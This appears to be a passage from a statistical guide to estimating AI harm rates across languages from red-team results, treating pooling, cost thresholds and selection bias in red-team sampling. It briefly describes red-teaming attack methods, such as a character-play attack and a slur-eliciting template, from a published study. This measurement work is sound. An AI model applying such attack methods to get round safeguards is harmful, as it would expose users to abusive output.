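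Constraining the estimates would raise H's typical error from 5.4 points to 6.0 if the mean and A were known. Constrained estimates are useful for showing how much the subgroups differ, but H's constrained estimate of 22.6% is not better evidence about H than the EBLUP's 18.0%, since both use the same ten responses.

### The cost of a miss and of a false alarm

Whether to act on H's result depends on the costs as well as the estimate. Suppose that a language counts as dangerous if its true harm rate is above 20%, and that missing a dangerous language costs k times as much as a false alarm. If P is the probability that the language is dangerous, the expected cost of ignoring it is k × P and the expected cost of raising an alarm is 1 − P. The team should raise the alarm if

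P > 1 / (1 + k)

Under the Beta(2, 18) prior used earlier, P is 28% for H, 18% for F and 6% for D. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 9%, so the team should act on H and F. The threshold rises to 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and the team should then act on none of the three. Acting on H is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

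The same reasoning can produce a single cautious estimate. If underestimating the rate by one point is ten times as bad as overestimating it by one point, the best estimate is the 91st percentile of the plausible rates. For H that is about 26%, compared with a mean of 16.7%. This makes explicit a preference for caution that a limit on pooling leaves implicit in the choice of d.

How much a false alarm matters also depends on what the team does in response. If the team only collects another forty responses, a false alarm wastes little work and the threshold should be low. If the team blocks the model in that language, or trains it to refuse more often there, a false alarm harms people with legitimate requests, so the team should require stronger evidence.

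### Checking the result

A team that decides to look into H could proceed as follows.

1. **Re-read the responses.** Two people who know the language should apply the success criteria without seeing the judge's labels. They should read all ten responses, because re-reading only the three flagged ones could lower the rate but never raise it. If one of the three turned out to be harmless, H's direct estimate would fall to 20% and its EBLUP to about 14%. G's twelve harmless responses deserve the same treatment, since a judge that can't read a language may pass everything.

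2. **Rerun the prompts.** The team should check the settings and the translations, then send each of the three prompts perhaps twenty more times. Frequent harm would rule out a broken run. No harm in twenty attempts would still leave a rate of up to 14% plausible for that prompt. Reworded versions show whether the weakness extends beyond the exact text. None of these reruns should count towards H's harm rate, because the team chose the prompts for having already failed.

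3. **Draw a fresh sample.** New prompts, chosen at random from H's target population, are the best test of whether the whole language is unusual. With forty independent responses, the team could decide in advance to treat eight or more harmful ones as confirmation. A language with a true rate of 10% would reach eight about 4% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% would fall short about 6% of the time.

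4. **Report the estimates together.** For H, these are the direct estimate of 30%, the EBLUP of 18.0% and the limited estimate of 21.4%, along with the result of the fresh sample. For graded scores such as V's, they are the mean of 0.27, the robust estimate of 0.125 and the corrected estimate of 0.15.

If a subgroup's direct and robust estimates are far apart, a few responses account for most of the result, and the team should read those first. A large gap between the direct and pooled estimates means the subgroup has too little data to support a rate so far from those of the other subgroups, so the team should collect more.

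The team should also record every response it removes and why. It has good reason to correct a label if the judge misread a refusal, but not just because the score was far from the others, since a real weakness would look the same.

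## When red-team attempts are not a random sample

The pooling methods described so far assume that a subgroup's sampled responses are representative of the ones the evaluator wants to know about. But red teamers are trying to find failures, so a harm rate estimated from their attempts can be far too high or too low. More attempts of the same kind don't reduce this error, and pooling carries it into the subgroup estimates without revealing it.

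### What survey methods assume

A statistical office that samples at random knows each household's probability of selection and can weight that household's answers by the inverse, so a household with half the usual chance counts double. A red team that draws its prompts at random can do the same. In the earlier example, plain requests produced harm 5% of the time and disguised ones 20%. If the team wants the rate for an even mix but has drawn 20 plain requests and 80 disguised ones, counting each plain request four times corrects the raw rate from about 17% to 12.5%.

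Without such weights, the analyst has to assume that sampling is non-informative, meaning that, given the model's covariates, selection doesn't depend on the outcome. A response-level model with attack type as a predictor meets this condition in the example if the team chose at random within each type. Pfeffermann points out that all the small area studies in his review make this assumption, at least implicitly, and that ignoring informative sampling can severely bias the results.

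The EBLUP needs the assumption because its sampling errors have to average zero. M-quantile estimates need it because each subgroup's average q-score has to represent the untested prompts as well as the tested ones. Fabrizi, Salvati and colleagues (2014) explain in *Outlier robust model-assisted small area estimation* that the standard M-quantile method also does not use weights on individual responses. Even if the team knows its selection probabilities, the estimates may not approach the true values as the sample grows, unless every prompt in a subgroup had the same chance of selection. Fabrizi and colleagues developed a version that does use the weights.

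### How testers choose their attempts

An early data set from Anthropic shows how far red teaming can depart from random sampling. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers on language models that are long obsolete. Testers were instructed to make the AI "behave badly" and could pick their own topics.

About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some workers were much better at attacking than others. Anthropic paid for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term starting with a given letter for a given group. A worker could produce dozens of near-identical attacks this way.

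The interface also biased the sample, because testers saw two responses at each turn and continued with the more harmful one. If every response had an independent 10% chance of being harmful, the worse of two would be harmful 19% of the time.

Some attacks are missing from the data set. Ganguli and colleagues found no attempts to obtain harmful programs, although the models had been trained on some Python code. The data set also doesn't include a successful attack discovered by Anthropic's own staff, who asked the model to play a malevolent character. A count of zero for either type would only show that no worker had tried it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) similarly notes that harms to groups such as migrants or young people may go unexamined if a data set has no prompts that reflect their experiences.

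The study assigned testers to models at random, without telling them which model they faced. This makes comparisons between models much more credible, because skilled testers could not concentrate on one model. The main comparisons also held after the researchers adjusted for the most prolific workers and for differences in skill. However, the randomisation can't have covered all the attacks at once, since Anthropic built two of the four types of model using data from attacks on a third. Testers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, but that rate describes these workers under these instructions. Even with random assignment, it is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would have met harmful output.

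Instructions alone can change the success rate of attacks. In the 22,500 simulated attacks by Feffer and colleagues, the vaguest and the most specific descriptions of a risk both led to more successes than descriptions in between. Success rates were higher when the instructions gave examples of harm and lower when they explicitly defined it. If coordinators in eight countries each write their own instructions, some of the resulting differences in rates will look like differences between languages.

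Testers also build on what works. Suppose that 5% of a tester's new ideas succeed, and that the tester follows each of those successes with four variations, half of which succeed. For every 100 new ideas, the log will contain 120 attempts and 15 successes, a rate of 12.5%. That rate is correct for the log, but it is two and a half times the rate for new ideas.

### Stopping at the first success

Some testers stop once they have found a failure. Suppose that every attempt has an independent 10% chance of success and that each tester stops at the first one. A tester who succeeds on attempt N has a personal success rate of 1/N. The average of these personal rates is

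average rate = −p × ln(p) / (1 − p) = 0.1 × 2.303 / 0.9 = 25.6%

The average is far above 10% because one tester in ten succeeds on the first attempt and records a rate of 100%, while a tester who needs 30 attempts counts only once in the average. Recruiting more testers doesn't remove the bias, because the average settles at 25.6%.

Dividing total successes by total attempts solves the problem. Each tester contributes one success and, on average, ten attempts, so the ratio approaches 10% as the number of testers grows. With few testers it is still slightly too high, at about 10.5% for twenty. The ratio also stays consistent if testers give up after ten attempts, as long as the team keeps the records of those who never succeeded. If the team recorded only the testers who succeeded, the ratio would be 21.5%.

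Suppose that H's three harmful responses out of ten came from three testers, who succeeded on their first, third and sixth attempts respectively. Their personal rates average 50%. The ratio of totals, which is the direct estimate used throughout, is 30%. If a fixed number of testers all continue until they succeed, the unbiased estimate is (successes − 1)/(attempts − 1), which is 2/9, or 22%. In a subgroup this small, the estimate can therefore depend heavily on why the testers stopped.

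The ratio of totals is biased when testers differ in skill. If half of them succeed on 5% of attempts and half on 20%, the weaker testers need 20 attempts on average to succeed and the stronger ones need five. The ratio is then 2/25, or 8%, although the average success rate across testers is 12.5%. It is too low because weaker testers contribute more attempts. The share of testers who succeed on their first attempt avoids this bias and would average 12.5%, but it discards most of the data.

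A simpler solution is to fix the number of attempts in advance. If testers adapt their attacks as they go, the team can instead estimate the chance that a campaign succeeds within a set number of attempts. In the example with equal skill, the chance of success within ten attempts would be 65%.

### Selection bias in the pooled estimates

To see what selection does to the EBLUP, add a bias b_i to the model for the direct estimate:

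p_i = θ_i + b_i + e_i

Here b_i is the difference between the harm rate the team's way of choosing attempts would produce with unlimited data and the true harm rate for the target the evaluator defined.

If every subgroup has the same bias b, all the direct estimates and their mean rise by b. The gaps between subgroups don't change, so the estimate of the between-subgroup variance A and the weights stay the same if the sampling variances do. Every pooled estimate is then too high by b. The bias doesn't change the ranking, but nothing in the output would alert the analyst to it. A shared bias affects M-quantile estimates for graded scores in the same way, because it moves all the fitted lines together.

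A search for failures is more likely to multiply rates than to add a constant to them. If the search had doubled every rate in the running example, the true rates would be half as far apart as the observed ones, and H's own data should get a weight of about 0.24 instead of 0.39.

Biases that vary between subgroups do further damage. If they are unrelated to the true rates and have variance B, the analyst's estimate of A will really be an estimate of A + B. The model counts the biases as real differences and gives the direct estimates too much weight:

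weight used = (A + B) / (A + B + D_i)

best weight = A / (A + B + D_i)

Suppose half of the variance estimated earlier, 0.0049, came from biases that average zero. The table shows the consequences for three of the subgroups and for a hypothetical one with 10,000 responses. The reported errors are calculated as if the mean and variance were known.

| Subgroup | Responses | Weight used | Best weight | Reported typical error | Actual typical error |
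|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 10 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 5.4 points | 4.9 points |
| D | 60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 3.1 points | 4.9 points |
| A | 200 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 1.9 points | 4.9 points |
| Imaginary | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.3 points | 4.9 points |

With this split, the actual error is the same at every sample size, but the reported error shrinks almost to zero as the sample grows. The largest subgroups therefore have the most misleading error bars. The best weight would give H an estimate of 14.0% instead of 18.0%, but the analyst can't calculate that weight because the counts alone don't separate A from B.

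Biases can also be related to the predictors. If the most skilled testers worked in the languages with little training text, the coefficient for training text would partly reflect their skill. The pooled rate for an untested language would then be too high or too low, depending on how much training text it has.

### Why robust methods don't help

Robust estimates limit the influence of a minority of unusual values. But most attempts in a red-team log may come from a deliberate search, and the unusual values may come from the few attempts that were not part of it.

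Suppose a subgroup has ten graded harm scores. Eight come from testers looking for failures: 0.50, 0.55, 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.70. The other two, 0.05 and 0.15, come from randomly drawn prompts. The random prompts average 0.10, and the mean of all ten scores is 0.50. The Huber estimate, which caps the influence of outliers, is 0.56 with the usual tuning constant. It is further than the mean from the random prompts' average because the random prompts' scores are the ones capped as outliers.

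Čiginas (2026) draws the same distinction in *Diagnostics-guided variance-inflated Fay-Herriot estimation from non-probability samples*. Robust EBLUP and M-quantile methods protect against outlying units or unusual areas, whereas selection bias makes the estimates that go into the model unreliable.

### Meng's error identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula for how far the average of any sample is from the average of the population it came from:

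sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population. The term ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the population between the outcome and being in the sample. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the sample arose. Random sampling works because it keeps ρ close to zero, typically around 1/√N for a population of size N.

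Suppose a developer has a log of 10,000 prompts, 5% of which would produce harm, and a red team picks 500 prompts from the log. If the correlation between being picked and producing harm is 0.05, the error is 0.05 × 4.36 × 0.218, or 4.7 percentage points, so the team would observe a harm rate of 9.7%. A correlation of 0.05 here means that the team was about twice as likely to pick a harmful prompt as a harmless one, which seems a small preference for people who are looking for harm.

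Meng also calculates the size of a random sample that would have the same mean squared error:

effective sample size ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

For the 500 prompts this is about 21. Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election, where voters who supported Donald Trump were slightly less likely to report their support in a large survey. The correlation was about −0.005. With that correlation, responses from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

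An analyst who applied the usual formula to such a sample would get a very narrow interval around the wrong value. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found the same pattern in a 2024 election poll, where states with larger samples had larger errors in predicting Trump's vote share.

The sample alone isn't enough to estimate ρ, because it includes only selected cases. Meng suggests taking a plausible range for ρ from earlier studies where the true result later became known, as it does after an election. Red teams have no equivalent of an election result, but they could learn something about ρ from a past exercise that included a random sample as well as a search.

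The identity also leaves out errors in the recorded outcomes. Meng says it applies when the recorded values can be trusted, and *Big data, big problems* (2021) criticises its use on surveys partly because it ignores every source of error except biased sampling. In red teaming, a judge's mistakes are a further source of error that the identity does not cover.

The number of possible prompts, N, also has no natural limit. It depends on whether two paraphrases count as one prompt or two, and the fraction sampled, f, is practically zero. As N grows with the same sample, ρ shrinks and √((1 − f)/f) grows, so their product can stay the same even though neither has a useful meaning. Meng's figure for voters therefore can't serve as a benchmark for red teams.

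The idea still applies when the set of prompts is unlimited. The bias is then the covariance between harm and how much more often the team tries a prompt than it appears in the target distribution. The effective sample size becomes p(1 − p)/bias², where p is the true harm rate. This formula doesn't use N, and it gives 21 for the example above.

### Benchmarks and ordinary use

With a fixed benchmark, testers don't decide when to stop or improvise prompts, but someone still chose the prompts. Kaur compared two widely used benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from the public LMSYS-Chat-1M collection. On a measure based on word frequencies, the average similarity was 0.18 between benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and user queries. With text embeddings, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055. On other measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about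 as far from each other as from the user queries, so agreement between them wouldn't show that either represents real use.

Kaur cautions that LMSYS-Chat-1M contains ordinary conversations, while the most serious risks come from people who deliberately attack a model. A benchmark could be far from ordinary queries but close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

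The gap matters most when a test finds no harm. If a model gave no harmful responses to AdvBench's 520 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate would be 0.57% for prompts of that kind. This result would not bound the harm rate in real use, because the harm could lie in a type of prompt that the benchmark barely covers. A bound for real use requires an assumption about how real prompts differ from the benchmark's. For instance, if no type of prompt were more than 20 times as common in real use as in the benchmark, the harm rate in real use could be at most 20 times as high, or about 11%.

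### Drawing prompts and testers at random

The most reliable remedy is to sample prompts at random from a list that represents the target population. A developer can use its logs. An outside evaluator without access to logs can sample from a large set of generated prompts, but the estimated rate will then apply to the generator's mix of prompts. Logs also lack the attacks that people will invent after the next release, and they contain few prompts in languages that the product serves badly.

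Random draws from a log are inefficient when harm is rare. Suppose a filter flags 2% of prompts as risky, and the model produces harm for 10% of those and 0.01% of the rest. The overall rate is about 0.21%. A simple random sample of 1,000 prompts would have a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. Drawing 500 from each group and weighting the results by the groups' true shares reduces this to 0.05 points. A simple random sample would have to be nearly eight times as large to match that. However, a single harmful response among the 500 unflagged prompts would add about 0.2 points to the weighted estimate, roughly doubling it.

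If human creativity is part of the test, the team can randomise people instead of prompts. Assigning testers to harm topics at random, with the same instructions and a fixed number of attempts, prevents skill from differing systematically between topics. The team can then compare harm rates between topics for that group of testers. But with eight topics and only a handful of testers, one topic may still get an unusually skilled tester by chance, so each tester should work on several topics in random order.

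Languages are harder, because few testers speak all eight. The team can estimate the rates using translations of the same randomly drawn prompts, and let native speakers search freely for weaknesses that the translated prompts would miss.

### A random sample beside the free search

A team can spend part of its budget on random draws to estimate the harm rate and the rest on free search to find the worst failures. The simplest analysis keeps the two sets of responses separate and pools only the random ones.

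Combining a random sample with a biased one can be more accurate. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, compared the available methods using census survey records for 1.5 million Californians in 281 areas. They estimated the share of people with means-tested public health coverage, which was 60.3% overall. They drew a random sample of about 7,300 people and a biased one of about 74,000, and repeated this 100 times at each of three levels of bias. The biased sample's overall average was 3, 6 or 19 percentage points too low. By Meng's formula, its 74,000 responses were equivalent to about 255, 64 and 7 random ones, respectively.

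The table gives the typical error for an area, in percentage points, at each level of bias.

| Method | 3 points too low | 6 points too low | 19 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, direct estimates | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Random sample, partial pooling | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Biased sample, adjusted to known population counts | 3.5 | 5.5 | 17.5 |
| Both samples, weighted by age, race and sex | 3.3 | 5.4 | 16.8 |
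| Both samples, weighted by the outcome as well | 2.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Random sample, with the biased one as a prior | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

The methods in the last four rows also use partial pooling. They improved on the small random sample when the bias was mild, but two of them failed badly when it was severe. With weights based on age, race and sex, the 95% intervals contained the true value 81%, 44% and 0.1% of the time at the three levels of bias. Selection depended mainly on income, which the models didn't include, so their adjustments couldn't remove the bias.

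The most accurate method used the outcome to help estimate each person's probability of being in the biased sample. This requires the random sample to record the outcome too. Population surveys often don't record it, but a red team will normally have harm labels for both samples. Even this method's intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time when the bias was most severe.

Using the biased sample as a prior is the more cautious choice. Kawano and colleagues give the biased sample less influence the more its regression coefficients differ from those of the random sample, so at worst their method did about as well as using the random sample alone.

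To apply the outcome-based correction to the running example, suppose that all 542 responses came from free search, and that the red team also tests 200 randomly drawn prompts with the same mix of languages, eight of which produce harm. The odds of harm are 0.088 in the search and 0.042 in the random sample, so harmful responses are 2.1 times as likely to enter the search log as harmless ones. Dividing the odds of H's pooled estimate by 2.1 lowers it from 18.0% to 9.4%.

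This assumes that the search exaggerates the odds equally in every language. The factor of 2.1 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1.0 to 4.6, so H's corrected estimate could be from 4.6% to 18%, even before allowing for the uncertainty in H's own data. The California study's corrections were more precise than a red team's are likely to be, because it had thousands of random responses and a common outcome.

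### Adjusting to known use

Poststratification divides prompts into types, estimates a harm rate for each type, and averages those rates, weighting each by the type's known share of real use. The multilevel version uses partial pooling for types with little data. For the plain and disguised requests, if 95% of real requests were plain, the adjusted rate would be 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%, compared with a raw rate of 17%.

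The method corrects for the mix of types but not for the choice of prompts within a type. Suppose the plain requests produced harm 5% of the time only because testers picked the ones they thought would work, and users' plain requests produce harm 1% of the time. The true overall rate would then be 1.95%, and the adjusted estimate would be almost three times that. Selection within the most common type biases the estimate most, because that type has the largest weight.

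Using more types makes the assumption more plausible but leaves fewer responses in each type. The team also needs to know the shares, which usually requires access to the developer's logs.

### Modelling the selection

An analyst can also build the selection process into the model. The stopping rule is an easy case, because the analyst knows exactly when testers stopped. Free search is harder, since nobody knows the probability that a tester would think of a particular prompt.

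Pfeffermann describes a correction he and Michail Sverchkov developed in 2007 for surveys in which the chance of selection depends on the outcome. It assumes that each one-unit increase in the outcome multiplies the expected sampling weight by e^b. If outcomes are normally distributed, the average among the unsampled cases then differs from the sample model's prediction by b × σ_e², where σ_e² is the variance within subgroups.

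If graded harm scores have a within-subgroup standard deviation of 0.2 and b is −2.5, a response scoring 1 is about 12 times as likely to enter the sample as one scoring 0. The correction is then −2.5 × 0.2², or −0.10, which would lower an estimate of 0.30 to 0.20. In a survey, the analyst can estimate b from the recorded weights. A red team without weights would have to guess b, and any error in the guess would carry over into the correction.

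Čiginas instead makes the pooling model account for which subgroups have weak data. The method scores each subgroup on how much of its population the data cover, how uneven the weights are, and how well the weighted sample matches known facts about the population. It then adds variance to the subgroups that score poorly, so the model pools them more.

The test used 2,839 Lithuanian businesses in 23 industries. The method could use turnover only for the 2,232 businesses in tax records, which over-represent large firms. The weighted estimates for each industry were off by 61% on average, and ordinary Fay-Herriot pooling reduced this only to 58%, because it assumed their estimated variances were correct. The new method reduced it to 13%. When the weights also had to match each industry's turnover for the previous year, the improvement was much smaller, from 38% to 34%.

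These results come from one population, and Čiginas says that the method can't identify selection bias that the diagnostics don't measure. A red team could adapt the idea by scoring each language on its number of independent testers and on how closely its mix of prompts matches known use. But the method pulls subgroups that score poorly towards the mean of the others. If the whole exercise exaggerates harm, that mean will be too high. And if a poorly tested language has a high harm rate, the extra pooling will help to hide it.

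### Sensitivity bounds

When the team has no random sample and no credible model of how prompts were selected, it can at least show how its estimates depend on the selection. The strictest approach assumes nothing about the untested prompts. If a team tests 100 prompts from a list of 1,000 and eight produce harm, the harm rate for the whole list lies between 0.8% and 90.8%. For an unlimited set of prompts, the range is 0% to 100%.

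A more useful range comes from asking how strongly the search could have favoured harmful responses. Let k be the number of times as likely a harmful response is to enter the log as a harmless one. Then

true odds of harm = observed odds / k

| k | Overall rate | D, pooled | H, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 24.6% | 30.5% |
| 1 (no selection) | 8.1% | 14.0% | 18.0% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 7.5% | 9.9% |
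| 3 | 2.9% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.2% | 4.2% |

The first row covers the possibility that the testers missed failures that real users or attackers would find. This is the main concern for G. G's observed rate stays at zero for every value of k, but k = 0.5 would raise the upper bound on its harm rate from 22.1% to 36.2%.

The team can also use the table to report how much selection would change a decision. H's estimate falls below a limit of 10% once k reaches about 2, so a claim that H exceeds that limit assumes the search was only mildly selective. The ranking of H and D is even more sensitive to selection. If k were 1.35 times as large in H as in D, perhaps because H had a slightly better tester, the two languages would have the same estimated harm rate.
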